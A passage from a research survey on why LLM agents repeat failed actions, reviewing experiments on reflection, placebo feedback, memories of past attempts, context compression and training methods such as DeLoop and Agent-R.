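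A reflection may add little if the model already checks its work. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested coding agents on 110 engineering simulations, with and without an instruction to reflect before running the simulation. The agents solved 106 either way. With only four failures, the test could hardly have detected a benefit, but it also gives no reason to add the instruction.

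### Replacing the reflection with other text

A resampling baseline can show whether reflection helps, but not whether the agent responds to what the reflection says. Any extra text might help by interrupting a pattern or by making the model spend longer on its answer. Some researchers have therefore replaced the reflection or the feedback with a placebo.

#### Lessons that agents ignore

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied agents that learn from earlier tasks without changing the model's weights. The agents' context includes complete trajectories of successful runs and short lessons that a model has drawn from successes and failures. The researchers altered each kind of material in turn and checked whether success rates changed.

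Researchers replaced some lessons with irrelevant statements, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", and others with meaningless symbols. In most tests, the agents did about as well as before. But shuffling the trajectories or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually lowered the agents' success rates considerably.

The same thing happened in ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, so competition from the trajectories doesn't explain it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, removing the lessons hurt the agent's results, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference and sometimes improved the results. Having some text there apparently mattered more than its content.

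Zhao, Wang and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the context contributed to the model's output. In Qwen3-32B, the lessons contributed little at any layer, while the current trajectory dominated the later layers. So an agent that has just issued the same command three times may be influenced more by those commands than by a lesson advising against them.

One reason for caution is that the lessons came from other tasks and were often very general, whereas a Reflexion-style reflection describes a failure on the same task. Another is that the researchers mostly measured success, and an agent could follow different advice, take different actions and succeed just as often.

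The lessons did change how some of the agents acted, but for the worse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked at WebArena tasks that agents solved without lessons but failed with them. In about a third of these failures in the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had relied on a lesson that didn't fit the current page. With Qwen3-32B, the lessons had distracted the agent from its goal in 79% of the failures.

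#### Placebos in code repair

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* tested placebo feedback with small coding models on 378 short programming tasks. After a failure, a model got up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions. In the first, it saw only the original task. In the others, it also saw its failed program, along with a notice saying only that the program was wrong, the test results, or the test results and an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

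| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Task only | Program and bare notice | Program and test results | Program, test results and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The test results didn't help significantly more than the bare notice, which suggests that the models made little use of them. Seeing the failed program hurt the two smaller models. When a model could see it, 33% to 68% of new attempts were nearly identical to the previous one, compared with 2% to 14% when it saw only the task.

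Reflection reduced near-identical attempts by about a third, but it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as starting over, with no significant gain. An agent that reflects while its failed actions are still in its context may get similar results.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) provides more evidence that the content of feedback can matter. The study tested even smaller models on 290 cases in which the model had already failed the problem eight times. One version of the prompt contained the failed program and facts from running it. The placebo version contained the same program but replaced the facts with the same number of bullet points of general advice. The models solved 15 more cases with the facts than with the placebo.

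Even so, the models solved 26 cases with the facts and 26 when they started over. The facts may only have undone the harm caused by showing the failed program. The advantage over the placebo also reversed in a small separate sample, so it is not firm.

#### Better explanations, better repairs

Olausson and colleagues instead improved the feedback, replacing GPT-4's explanations of its failed programs with ones written by human programmers. The share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Explanations from a stronger model also improved repairs by GPT-3.5 and Code Llama.

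In these experiments, the same model wrote the repairs throughout, so the improvement must come from the explanations. GPT-4 could often act on a correct diagnosis that it couldn't produce itself. But the study with human programmers was small, and a person's explanation may include the solution as well as the cause of the failure.

#### Linking a diagnosis to an action

A diagnosis may also have more effect if it determines the next step. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova, 2026) tested six versions of reflection in a system that forecasts armed conflict. Structured diagnostic questions did no better than free-form reflection, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.296 and 0.297. A vocabulary for naming different kinds of uncertainty didn't help significantly either. Forecasts improved only when each kind of uncertainty led to a particular action.

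Nemkova's result fits VBL's results, where a diagnosis such as a missing prerequisite changed the agent's current goal. But it is only indirect evidence about agents, because it comes from a forecasting system, which doesn't get stuck on failed commands.

### When feedback identifies the fault

The strongest evidence that reflection can redirect an agent comes from Cheng and colleagues, who had models write programs for planning problems using a prescribed algorithm. After a language-model judge rejected a program's method, the next attempt passed the same check in 42 of 44 cases with reflection, compared with 40 of 101 when the model started afresh.

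In one of their examples of the change, Claude Sonnet 5 had to write a program that fills an order for pieces of different widths from as few lengths of stock as possible. The program searched some of the possible cutting patterns, found a solution that used 87 lengths, and reported it as optimal. But it had shown only that no solution using those patterns was better.

The judge explained this mistake, and the model turned the explanation into advice for its next attempt. The new program called a solution optimal only if

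z_IP = ⌈z_LP⌉

Here z_IP is the number of lengths in the program's solution, z_LP is the lowest number it could reach if it could use fractions of a length, and the brackets mean rounding up. No solution in whole lengths can use fewer than z_LP rounded up, so a solution that matches this number is optimal.

Both programs found a solution with 87 lengths and reported it as optimal. Comparing their outputs would have shown no change, but only the second program's reasoning was correct. The correction was probably not luck, since the model never dropped the faulty rule when it retried without feedback.

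The case meets the first two conditions for adaptation, a new action and a new diagnosis. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because the judge had already stated the fault. Most of the evidence also comes from this one model's habit.

Reflection was much less reliable when the feedback was vague. In 43 of the 59 failed attempts with reflection, the program ran correctly but its solution missed the target.

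In experiments by Bai and colleagues, reflections also made agents that act in an environment less likely to repeat a failed sequence of actions. However, the experiments compared having a reflection with having none, rather than with having a different reflection.

A reflection's influence on later trials isn't always helpful. In one shopping task, an agent with reflections and an agent without them started from the same failed trial. The agent without reflections tried a different product and succeeded on its second trial, while the agent with reflections failed all five of its remaining trials because its account of the failure kept misdirecting it.

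In ALFWorld, agents that did not see their reflections in about a quarter of their later trials solved 81.3% of the tasks, more than agents that always or never saw their reflections. The trials without reflections may have given these agents a chance to drop a wrong diagnosis.

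## Does a memory of failed attempts prevent new ones?

A memory of failed attempts prevents some repeats, but agents often repeat actions recorded in it. In one comparison, agents with a ledger of the actions they had tried looped about as often as agents with an ordinary summary. Lessons from earlier tasks can raise success rates by several percentage points. In the one experiment that separates lessons from past successes and lessons from past failures, most of that gain came from successes and less than a third from failures.

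### Two kinds of memory

Some memories last for a single episode and help the agent track what it has done, while others carry lessons from finished tasks into new ones.

| Memory | What it stores | When the agent reads it | How it enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary | A shortened account of older steps | At every step after compression | In place of the old messages |
| List of actions | Earlier calls, often with their results | At every step after compression | As part of the summary |
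| Retrieval from the log | The full log, kept outside the context | When the scaffold finds entries that seem relevant | As excerpts |
| Lessons from earlier tasks | General advice drawn from finished runs | Usually from the start of a new task | In the system instructions or an extra message |

Reflexion's notes fall in between, since they outlast an episode but apply only to later trials at the same task.

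### Why a list of actions may not help

Chen and colleagues compared several single-episode memories on the same 300 CodeGym tasks, using Qwen3-8B.

| Memory | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 24,300 |
| Retrieval from the log | 42.7% | 27.7% | 26,100 |
| ACON (a summary prompt tuned for agents) | 46.3% | 29.3% | 20,500 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less important words) | 46.7% | 23.7% | 26,800 |
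| Summary with a trace of actions | 52.0% | 25.0% | 30,900 |
| Summary with a warning about past actions | 54.0% | 24.0% | 22,900 |
| Plain summary | 57.3% | 25.1% | 23,900 |
| Summary with a ledger of actions | 62.7% | 23.3% | 24,500 |

Retrieval reduced looping by nearly 15 points, more than chance would easily explain. It may work better than a list because the agent sees a few relevant records instead of all of them. The trace, the warning and the ledger each came within about five points of the plain summary, but each ran only once, so these differences could be due to chance.

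A structured trace of actions did not reduce looping compared with a plain summary in a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Among runs long enough for compression to start, 64.4% contained a loop with the trace, compared with 47.1% with the summary.

These results are consistent with the finding that one line about an action makes the agent much less likely to repeat it, because small chances of repetition add up over a run, as they do with the full history.

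A complete list of past attempts can also lack information the agent needs. In the server-counting task, an accurate list would show the earlier search and its result, but not that the agent had to mark the server as visited before searching again. An agent that doesn't work this out might repeat the search because it still needs the next server.

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on what an agent can do without a usable memory. Compression can turn two different histories into the same context, one in which the agent has taken an action and one in which it hasn't. Let δ be the lowest chance, over all such contexts, that the agent's next working action is a repeat. If the agent makes at most ε looping actions per task on average, then

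E[W] ≤ ε / δ

where W is the number of working actions it takes after the first compression. If at least a quarter of its actions are repeats, for example, an agent that averages one looping action per task can take only four working actions after compression. It can loop less only by doing less. A good memory lowers δ by letting the agent tell finished actions from new ones, but only if the agent uses it.

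### When history gets in the way

*TIDE* measures the value of an agent's history with a memory index:

MI = AUV with history − AUV without history

AUV is its efficiency score, the area under a curve that shows the share of tasks solved after each step.

In WebShop, the index was positive for all 17 models, ranging from 3.0 to 26.1 points. In FrozenLake, it was negative for seven. Phi-4-reasoning scored −21.9, GLM-4-9B scored −5.5, and the other five were between −0.5 and −2.2, which is too small to mean much on 100 puzzles. Only one model showed a large negative effect in FrozenLake, although *TIDE* describes the negative influence of memory as widespread.

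*TIDE* limited agents to their most recent turns and found that the last five gave most of the benefit of memory, so a short history may be enough for some tasks.

Summaries didn't solve the problem of agents being distracted by their history. *TIDE* had four small models summarise their own runs in five environments, and the efficiency score fell in 19 of the 20 pairings of model and environment. This may be because models of this size write poor summaries.

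### What happens just after compression

An agent may repeat a call after its context is compressed because the summary left out something it needs. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in AppWorld. At 590 points where the scaffold had compressed the context, the researchers restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue in two ways, with the recent steps in full or with the new summary. Each continuation lasted up to five actions.

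With the summary, the agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail with an error. Exact repeats of earlier calls rose by only 3 points at the first action, but they rose more at the second and stayed higher afterwards. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent first runs into errors because it lacks information, then goes back to recover that information.

The count includes any repeated call, whatever it returns, so some of the repeats are reasonable. For example, an agent that has lost a contact's phone number has to look it up again.

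The summaries also weakened the influence of recent steps on the agent's choices. Min and colleagues sampled 24 next actions from several versions of the context and measured how far each version's choices differed from those made with the full history, where 0 means no difference. The divergence was 0.149 when the recent steps remained in full, 0.233 when they were part of the summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, the summary kept only about 40% of the benefit of having the recent steps in full.

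*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that most compressions add a little extra work, while a few do severe damage, so an average can overstate the harm of a typical compression and hide the harm of the worst ones. Smaller context windows also reduced how reliably agents solved tasks more than they reduced the range of tasks agents could solve.

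#### A better summary prompt

Min and colleagues used these comparisons to improve the prompt for writing summaries. Their system, TRACE, scores a summary s as

Q(s) = E[G before] − E[G after]

where G is the number of actions that fail or repeat an earlier call in the next few steps. "Before" means that the agent continues with the uncompressed recent steps, and "after" means that it continues with the summary. A low score means that the summary has added errors or repeats.

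TRACE generated three summaries at each of 12 points and kept the best and worst. A language model compared these pairs and wrote five new prompts, without seeing what the agent had done next. The researchers then chose the prompt with which the agent most often solved a task twice in a row. The table shows the share of 168 separate test tasks solved, averaged over two runs. Every version except the uncompressed one had a limit of 4,096 tokens.

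| Context | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Oldest turns dropped | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| OpenClaw's summary prompt | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Hermes' summary prompt | 65.2% | 37.8% |
| ACON | 62.5% | 40.2% |
| TRACE | 77.1% | 84.5% |

Hermes' prompt calls for a numbered list of completed actions with their outcomes, and each summary begins with a warning not to repeat earlier work. Hermes' prompt still did worse than OpenClaw's simpler one with both models. TRACE's prompt instead specifies results without the steps that produced them. For example, if a call failed because of a wrong parameter name, the summary should contain the name that works.

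TRACE's prompt also contains advice about AppWorld, such as where to find contacts, how to log in and how to finish a task. This may be why Kimi did slightly better with TRACE than with its full history. Min and colleagues selected the summaries partly because they led to fewer repeats, but their test results cover success and the number of steps, not repeats. With TRACE, the agents took about as many steps as without compression, which is consistent with less repeated work but doesn't measure it directly.

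### Recording an action, a cause or an instruction

The shopping-cart run shows why the form of a record matters. After the first failed edit, a memory could contain any of these entries:

| What it records | Entry | Repeats it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Replacing `return price * qty` in `cart.py` failed with "string not found" | Steps 3 and 4 |
| The cause | `cart.py` calls the variable `quantity` | Steps 3 to 5 |
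| An instruction | View the lines before editing them | Steps 3 to 5, and similar mistakes in other files |

The agent can record the failed action immediately, but that record doesn't rule out the shortened edit in step 5. Recording the cause would prevent that edit, but the agent doesn't know the cause until it opens the file in step 6. If it records a guess instead, such as "the search text is too long", the memory may lead it to make the shortened edit. The instruction works even if the agent doesn't know the cause, provided the agent follows it.

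Min and colleagues found this kind of wrong diagnosis while developing TRACE. When a summary contained an incorrect variable name and the agent's code failed, the model improving the prompt often concluded that variables did not persist between sessions. It proposed this as a rule, although the agent's instructions stated the opposite. An agent that followed the rule would recreate variables it already had. The researchers then gave the model the agent's instructions so it could check for such contradictions.

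Chen and colleagues compared only wordings that recorded an action, its result or both. None stated a cause or gave an instruction. Research on memories that carry over between tasks comes closer to comparing such records with causes or instructions, but the versions it compares differ in several ways at once.

### Lessons from earlier tasks

*ExpeL* (2023), an early system of this kind, collects successful and failed attempts at a set of tasks. A language model compares each failure with a success on the same task and updates a list of insights. It then updates the list again using groups of successes. Comparing two attempts at the same task can reveal what the failed one did differently, but a task the agent has never solved adds nothing to the list.

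*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also draws lessons from failures that have no matching success. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, and another model call extracts several lessons. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. When a new task begins, the scaffold searches for lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the agent's system instructions.

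On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the share of tasks solved from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 3.4.

#### How much do failures contribute?

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether remembering failures helps an agent on WebArena's shopping tasks. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 39.0% of the tasks without a memory. They also tested Synapse, which stores whole trajectories, and AWM, which stores reusable workflows.

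| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Lessons from successes alone produced 7.5 points of ReasoningBank's 10.7-point gain, and adding lessons from failures produced the other 3.2, or about 30%. That share is very uncertain because 3.2 points is about six tasks. Including failures also puts more lessons in the store, and having more lessons might have helped regardless of their source.

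Including failed runs in memory helped ReasoningBank a little and hurt AWM, which suggests that a failed run is more useful as a lesson than as a routine to follow. The differences again amount to only a few tasks.

ReasoningBank probably does more to shorten successful runs than to get agents out of loops. On the shopping tasks, adding the memory reduced the average number of steps from 6.8 to 4.7 in successful runs and from 8.7 to 7.3 in failed ones. On GitLab tasks, failed runs averaged 15.7 steps without the memory and 15.5 with it. These failed GitLab runs might have become shorter if the lessons had helped agents abandon failing approaches, although an agent can also use the saved steps to try something else.

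The content of the lessons may not explain the whole gain. In the placebo tests by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, agents with ReasoningBank often did about as well when irrelevant text replaced the lessons.

#### Lessons for repairing software

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied CodeGym, built a similar memory for coding agents in *SWE-Exp*. Its entries describe how an earlier agent understood a problem and how to change the code. In one entry about a failed repair, the lesson is that the agent had focused on how a documentation tool finds cross-references when it should have looked at how the tool processes variable fields. Because this lesson identifies a wrong diagnosis, it could in principle prevent an agent from repeating the failed strategy.

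For each new problem, the scaffold finds ten similar ones. A language model picks the most useful one and rewrites the lesson from it to fit the new problem. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent solved 42.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one lesson and 37.8% with none. When the scaffold supplied the earlier problem and its correct patch instead of a lesson, the agent solved 36.0%.

None of their ablations removed only the lessons from failed repairs, so the effect of those lessons is unknown. The researchers also checked each earlier repair against the correct patch, which an agent in everyday use wouldn't have. At least some of the lessons draw on that patch to explain what the agent should have done.

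In one example, an agent without a lesson tried to fix a problem with Django, a web framework, by changing how Django prepares values for the database. With a lesson, the agent found the actual fault, which was in how the values were converted to text. The lesson seems to have changed the agent's strategy, but the difference may have been luck, because the agent solved different problems from test to test. It solved roughly 200 problems in each test with zero to four lessons, but only 131 problems in every test.

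### When agents follow the wrong lesson

A stored lesson can also make an agent persist with a bad approach. In an early version of SWE-Exp, the agent that planned the repair could cite lessons in its reasoning and instructions. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that it kept relying on them even after it had explored the code enough to know better, and sometimes used an unsuitable strategy. Supplying lessons as background information, without requiring the agent to use them, worked best.

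Giving the agent more lessons didn't help either. It solved 42.0% of problems with one lesson, 39.8% with two and 39.0% with four. The researchers attribute the drop to irrelevant or conflicting advice. A difference of two or three points could be chance, but there is no sign that more lessons make the agent more careful.

These findings are compatible with the placebo tests if agents ignore most lessons but follow a few too closely.

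A mistake could spread through such a memory if a model stores it as good advice and later agents follow it. ReasoningBank has few safeguards against this because it adds new lessons without removing old ones. Its judge correctly classified only 72.7% of the shopping runs as successes or failures, so some failed runs were probably labeled successes and produced lessons about what to do.

To test how much the judge's accuracy matters, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with simulated judges of varying accuracy. Success rates were similar when the judge was right 70% to 90% of the time, and highest when it was always right. They conclude that ReasoningBank tolerates errors in judging. Another possible explanation is that the agents made little use of the lessons, in which case neither wrong nor correct ones would have much effect.

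The evidence therefore suggests that agents may follow bad advice, but it doesn't trace any particular mistake from one task to the next. To test this directly, researchers could add a plausible but false lesson to the memory store, then count how many later agents act on it and how many new lessons repeat it.

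## Can training stop an agent from repeating itself?

Training can remove most of a small model's exact repeats, though partly because the agent stops sooner. After training with one method, an 8-billion-parameter model looped about a ninth as often but solved only slightly more tasks. A 32-billion-parameter model looped a third as often and solved about seven percentage points more. Methods that train a model to reflect on its errors also raise success rates, but most of their developers didn't measure repetition.

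### Learning from the agent's own loops

Chen and colleagues call their method DeLoop. It takes its training examples from runs in which the agent got stuck and later did something else:

1. The agent works on training tasks, with a scaffold that summarises its history.
2. A program finds every looping action (an identical call with an identical result).
3. For each looping action, the program finds the first later action in the run that is neither a looping action nor the same call.
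4. The program pairs the two actions with the context the agent had just before the looping action.
5. Training makes the model prefer the later action to the looping one in that context.

If the agent never breaks the loop, the program doesn't create a preference pair. In the server-counting task, the rejected action is the repeated search, and the preferred action is the call that marks the server as visited.

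The program reads only calls and observations, so it needs no answer key and can use failed runs. Of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

The first new action after a loop isn't always a good one. In the shopping-cart run, steps 3 and 4 repeat the failed edit, and step 5, the shortened edit, counts as new even though it has the same wrong variable name. DeLoop would train the agent to prefer step 5 to the repeated edit, when it should have opened the file. In one of Chen and colleagues' pairs, the preferred action is a final answer, so the method can also teach an agent to stop.

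#### The preference loss

DeLoop uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [πθ(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁺|x)] − β log [πθ(y⁻|x) / πref(y⁻|x)] )

- x is the context before the looping action, y⁻ is the looping action, and y⁺ is the later action that breaks the loop.
- πθ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an action, and πref is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. Each ratio therefore measures how much training has changed an action's probability.
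- β scales these changes. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.05. A small value lets the model move further from the original before the loss levels off.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1. The closer that number is to 1, the smaller the loss.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the difference is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. In Chen and colleagues' training logs, the average log-probability of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action fell less, from −44.0 to −51.1. The difference is then 0.05 × (92.0 − 7.1), or about 4.25, and the loss is about 0.014. Training reduced the loss by making the looping action much less likely, without making the preferred action more likely.

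The choice of preferred action still matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a random action from the same history, the loop rate fell only to 41.9%, compared with about 6% for the original pairs. Training the model to imitate the preferred actions, without showing it the looping ones, left the rate at 37.7%.

#### Results by model

All the runs below used CodeGym tasks and summarised histories.

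| Model | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models regained most of the success they had lost to summarising. DeLoop also raised the share of tasks Qwen3-32B solved with its full history from 46.3% to 51.3%, so it does more than compensate for poor summaries. The two weakest models gained least. They may have had no better action available once training had discouraged them from repeating the failed one.

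#### Penalties for repeated calls

Reinforcement learning can discourage repetition more directly, by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent repeats itself. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier method, RLTR, whose reward penalizes redundant tool calls. They tested a similar penalty with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

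| Training for Qwen3-8B | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Penalty for each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| The same penalty, with prompts from other environments added | 18.3% | 28.3% | 7.1 |
| One loop-based reward per episode | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 |
| Imitation of solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |

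The penalty worked much better when applied to individual steps than when the agent got a single reward at the end, probably because the single reward didn't identify which step to change. A reward for choosing the correct action had hardly reduced looping. In that experiment, only 2.7% of the groups contained responses with different rewards, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response scores the same.

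#### Transfer to other environments

DeLoop's training on CodeGym also reduced repetition on Terminal-Bench, where unproductive duplicate calls fell from 16.6 to 6.9 per task. This count doesn't measure whether the agent solved more tasks.

For most of the other tests, Chen and colleagues used DeLoop-Mix, which adds 4,635 pairs from ALFWorld and Terminal-Bench. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 web-research questions, DeLoop-Mix lowered the loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. The version trained only on CodeGym lowered it to 6.4%. Neither version had trained on web research, so the model had learned something more general than which CodeGym calls to avoid.

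DeLoop-Mix had mixed results in four other environments. Each has its own rule for detecting repeats, so the loop rates aren't comparable between rows.

| Environment | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

The two-point drop in ScienceWorld is small, but the agent had few successes and lost more than half of them. Most ScienceWorld runs still contained a loop after training.

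### Did the agent learn to adapt or to do less?

An agent that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to repeat itself, and DeLoop cut Qwen3-8B's runs to less than a third of their former length. A low loop rate therefore isn't enough to show that the agent has learned to adapt.

Chen and colleagues' limit on activity applies here. If each of the W working actions after compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, and the agent averages at most ε repeats per task, then

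δ · E[W] ≤ E[number of repeats] ≤ ε

With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the agent can take at most two working actions per task on average. To take ten without repeating itself more often, it would have to reduce δ to 0.05.

Chen and colleagues didn't estimate δ for any model. δ is also a minimum over all contexts, so if the agent's next action is certain to be new in even one context, δ is zero and the limit disappears. The formula is a good reason to report the number of steps alongside the loop rate, but we can't use it to determine which of the two changes DeLoop produced.

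#### Evidence that the agent became more selective

The share of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls that returned something new rose from 29.9% to 69.8%, so the agent was better at avoiding useless repeats than at avoiding repeats in general.

Both kinds of repeat fell sharply, which the share alone doesn't show. Chen and colleagues' figures for 900 runs imply that looping actions fell 97%, from about 3,360 to 105, and that informative repeats, which gave the agent new information, fell 83%, from about 1,430 to 240. The drop in informative repeats isn't necessarily a loss, since they were also more common in failed runs.

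Shorter runs don't explain the whole improvement. Looping actions made up 22.3% of the sixth to tenth steps before training and 4.1% afterwards. Of runs lasting 11 to 20 steps, 69.1% contained a loop before training and 29.2% afterwards.

#### Evidence that it stopped sooner

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They froze runs at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped and had each version of the model choose one action.

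| Next action | Untrained | DeLoop | Penalty for looping actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the looping action | 15.6% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Takes the action that later broke the loop | 20.8% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Gives a final answer | 3.6% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Does something else | 45.2% | 33.2% | 32.0% |
| Writes an invalid action | 14.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

DeLoop made the agent less likely to repeat the call and much more likely to give a final answer, but no more likely to take the action that had eventually broken the loop. The penalty had almost the same effect, although it never gave the model an alternative action to prefer.

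Answering early did little harm in CodeGym. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its runs on these tasks in 2.7 steps, while the untrained agent took 13.0 steps to solve the same share, so the extra steps apparently didn't help. Answering early could be harmful in a task where an early answer can't be right, such as repairing a program.

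Stronger training pushed the agent further towards stopping. With a learning rate almost four times as high, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, the lowest in that comparison, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks.

DeLoop can also discourage calls that the agent has never made, if the context mentions them. When the context contained only a note that the agent had proposed a call but not run it, training lowered the share of samples with that call from 73.9% to 41.0% at looping points and from 66.7% to 31.9% at retry points.

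Qwen3-32B took fewer steps and solved more tasks, which is better evidence of useful adaptation. But the tests at frozen points used only Qwen3-8B, so they don't show whether the larger model found better actions or just answered more often before reaching the 30-round limit.

### Training a model to reflect

Several methods train the model on reflections, or on what the agent does after reading one, whereas DeLoop doesn't teach the model to explain what went wrong.

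*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns failed runs into examples of recovery. The researchers use a tree search to try several continuations from the same point, some of which succeed. The model reads a failed continuation and identifies the first action it can recognise as wrong. The researchers cut the run there, insert a sentence acknowledging the error, and attach the successful continuation. They train the model to write that sentence and the actions that follow it, then repeat the procedure twice with the improved model.

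The successful continuation starts where the two branches separated, before the mistake, so the combined example makes sense only if the mistake didn't change anything the later actions depend on. An agent shopping online can usually go back and search again, but one that has deleted a file may not be able to continue as if the file still existed.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, have the model identify the earliest wrong step and write advice. Their method then returns the environment to that step, and the agent retries with the advice in its prompt. If the retry succeeds, training rewards the reflection too, so the model learns to write advice that leads to success. The steps before the mistake also share in the reward, but not the mistake or anything after it.

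For a simple case in which a retry either succeeds or fails, Guo and colleagues show that the update at the wrong step is proportional to

∇ log π(a⁺|s) − ∇ log π(a⁻|s)

Here s is the situation at that step, a⁻ is the failed action, and a⁺ is the one that led to success. The update raises the probability of a⁺ and lowers that of a⁻, as a DPO pair does. DeLoop only requires the preferred action to be new, but this method requires it to be part of a successful retry, so a second bad edit qualifies only if the agent later repairs the program.

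*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) uses a stronger model to write reflections, which the agent receives as hints. Some hints compare two attempts at the same task that took different paths, and others describe a loop and suggest an alternative. The agent continues from a saved state with the hint in its context, and the reward depends on how much better it does than in the original run. The researchers remove the hint before updating the agent, so that it learns to recover without help.

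Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, a different team from MIRAGE-Bench's, use no rewards. They start from expert demonstrations. At each step, the model proposes other actions, and the environment carries them out. The model compares the results and explains why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation c together with the expert's action a, with the loss

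L = −Σ log p(c, a | s)

where s is the situation the expert faced. The failed alternative isn't part of s, so the model practises avoiding a mistake, not recovering from one that is already in its history.

| Method | Main result | Repetition measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.7 points in three environments, compared with 65.1 for training on pairs of good and bad runs | Yes |
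| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B's success rate averaged 83.9% in four environments, compared with 75.9% when each retry started from the beginning | No, only success and the number of interactions |
| Li and Cai | Qwen3-8B's overall score on two tool-use benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 45.4, and the best competing method reached 42.8 | No, only success, errors and recoveries |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three models gained 0.6 to 15.0 points over imitating the expert, depending on the benchmark | No, only success |

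The 83.9% averages success within one, two and three attempts, so it isn't the chance of solving a task the first time.

#### Does the written reflection matter?

Agent-R randomly selects the sentence acknowledging the error from ten that the researchers wrote by hand, so the sentence can't explain the particular mistake. The model learns when to abandon a course of action and what to do next, and the reflection mainly marks the point where it changes course.

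Guo and colleagues found that the reflection's content mattered more. Without the advice, the share of tasks solved within three attempts fell from 94.5% to 87.5% in ALFWorld and from 78.1% to 50.5% in Minesweeper, a puzzle in which the player has to avoid hidden mines. But each retry uses the same board, so the advice can include the location of the mine that ended the previous attempt. Much of the benefit in Minesweeper may come from knowing that location, which is similar to learning from an answer key that the last answer was wrong.

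Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that explanations help when they are based on observed results. Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.3% of WebShop tasks after training to imitate the expert. Adding explanations written without trying the alternative actions lowered this to 25.0%, while adding explanations based on the results of those actions raised it to 58.2%. Training the model to predict the results, without explanations, worked about as well, at 58.6%. At least in WebShop, training on the observed results seems to have mattered more than explaining them.

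#### Recovery and repetition

Yuan and colleagues tested recovery directly by cutting failed runs by the untrained Llama model at a random step and having other models continue them. The Agent-R model averaged 46.8 points, compared with 10.8 for a model trained only on its own successful runs. Training on successes alone evidently didn't teach that model to continue well after a mistake.

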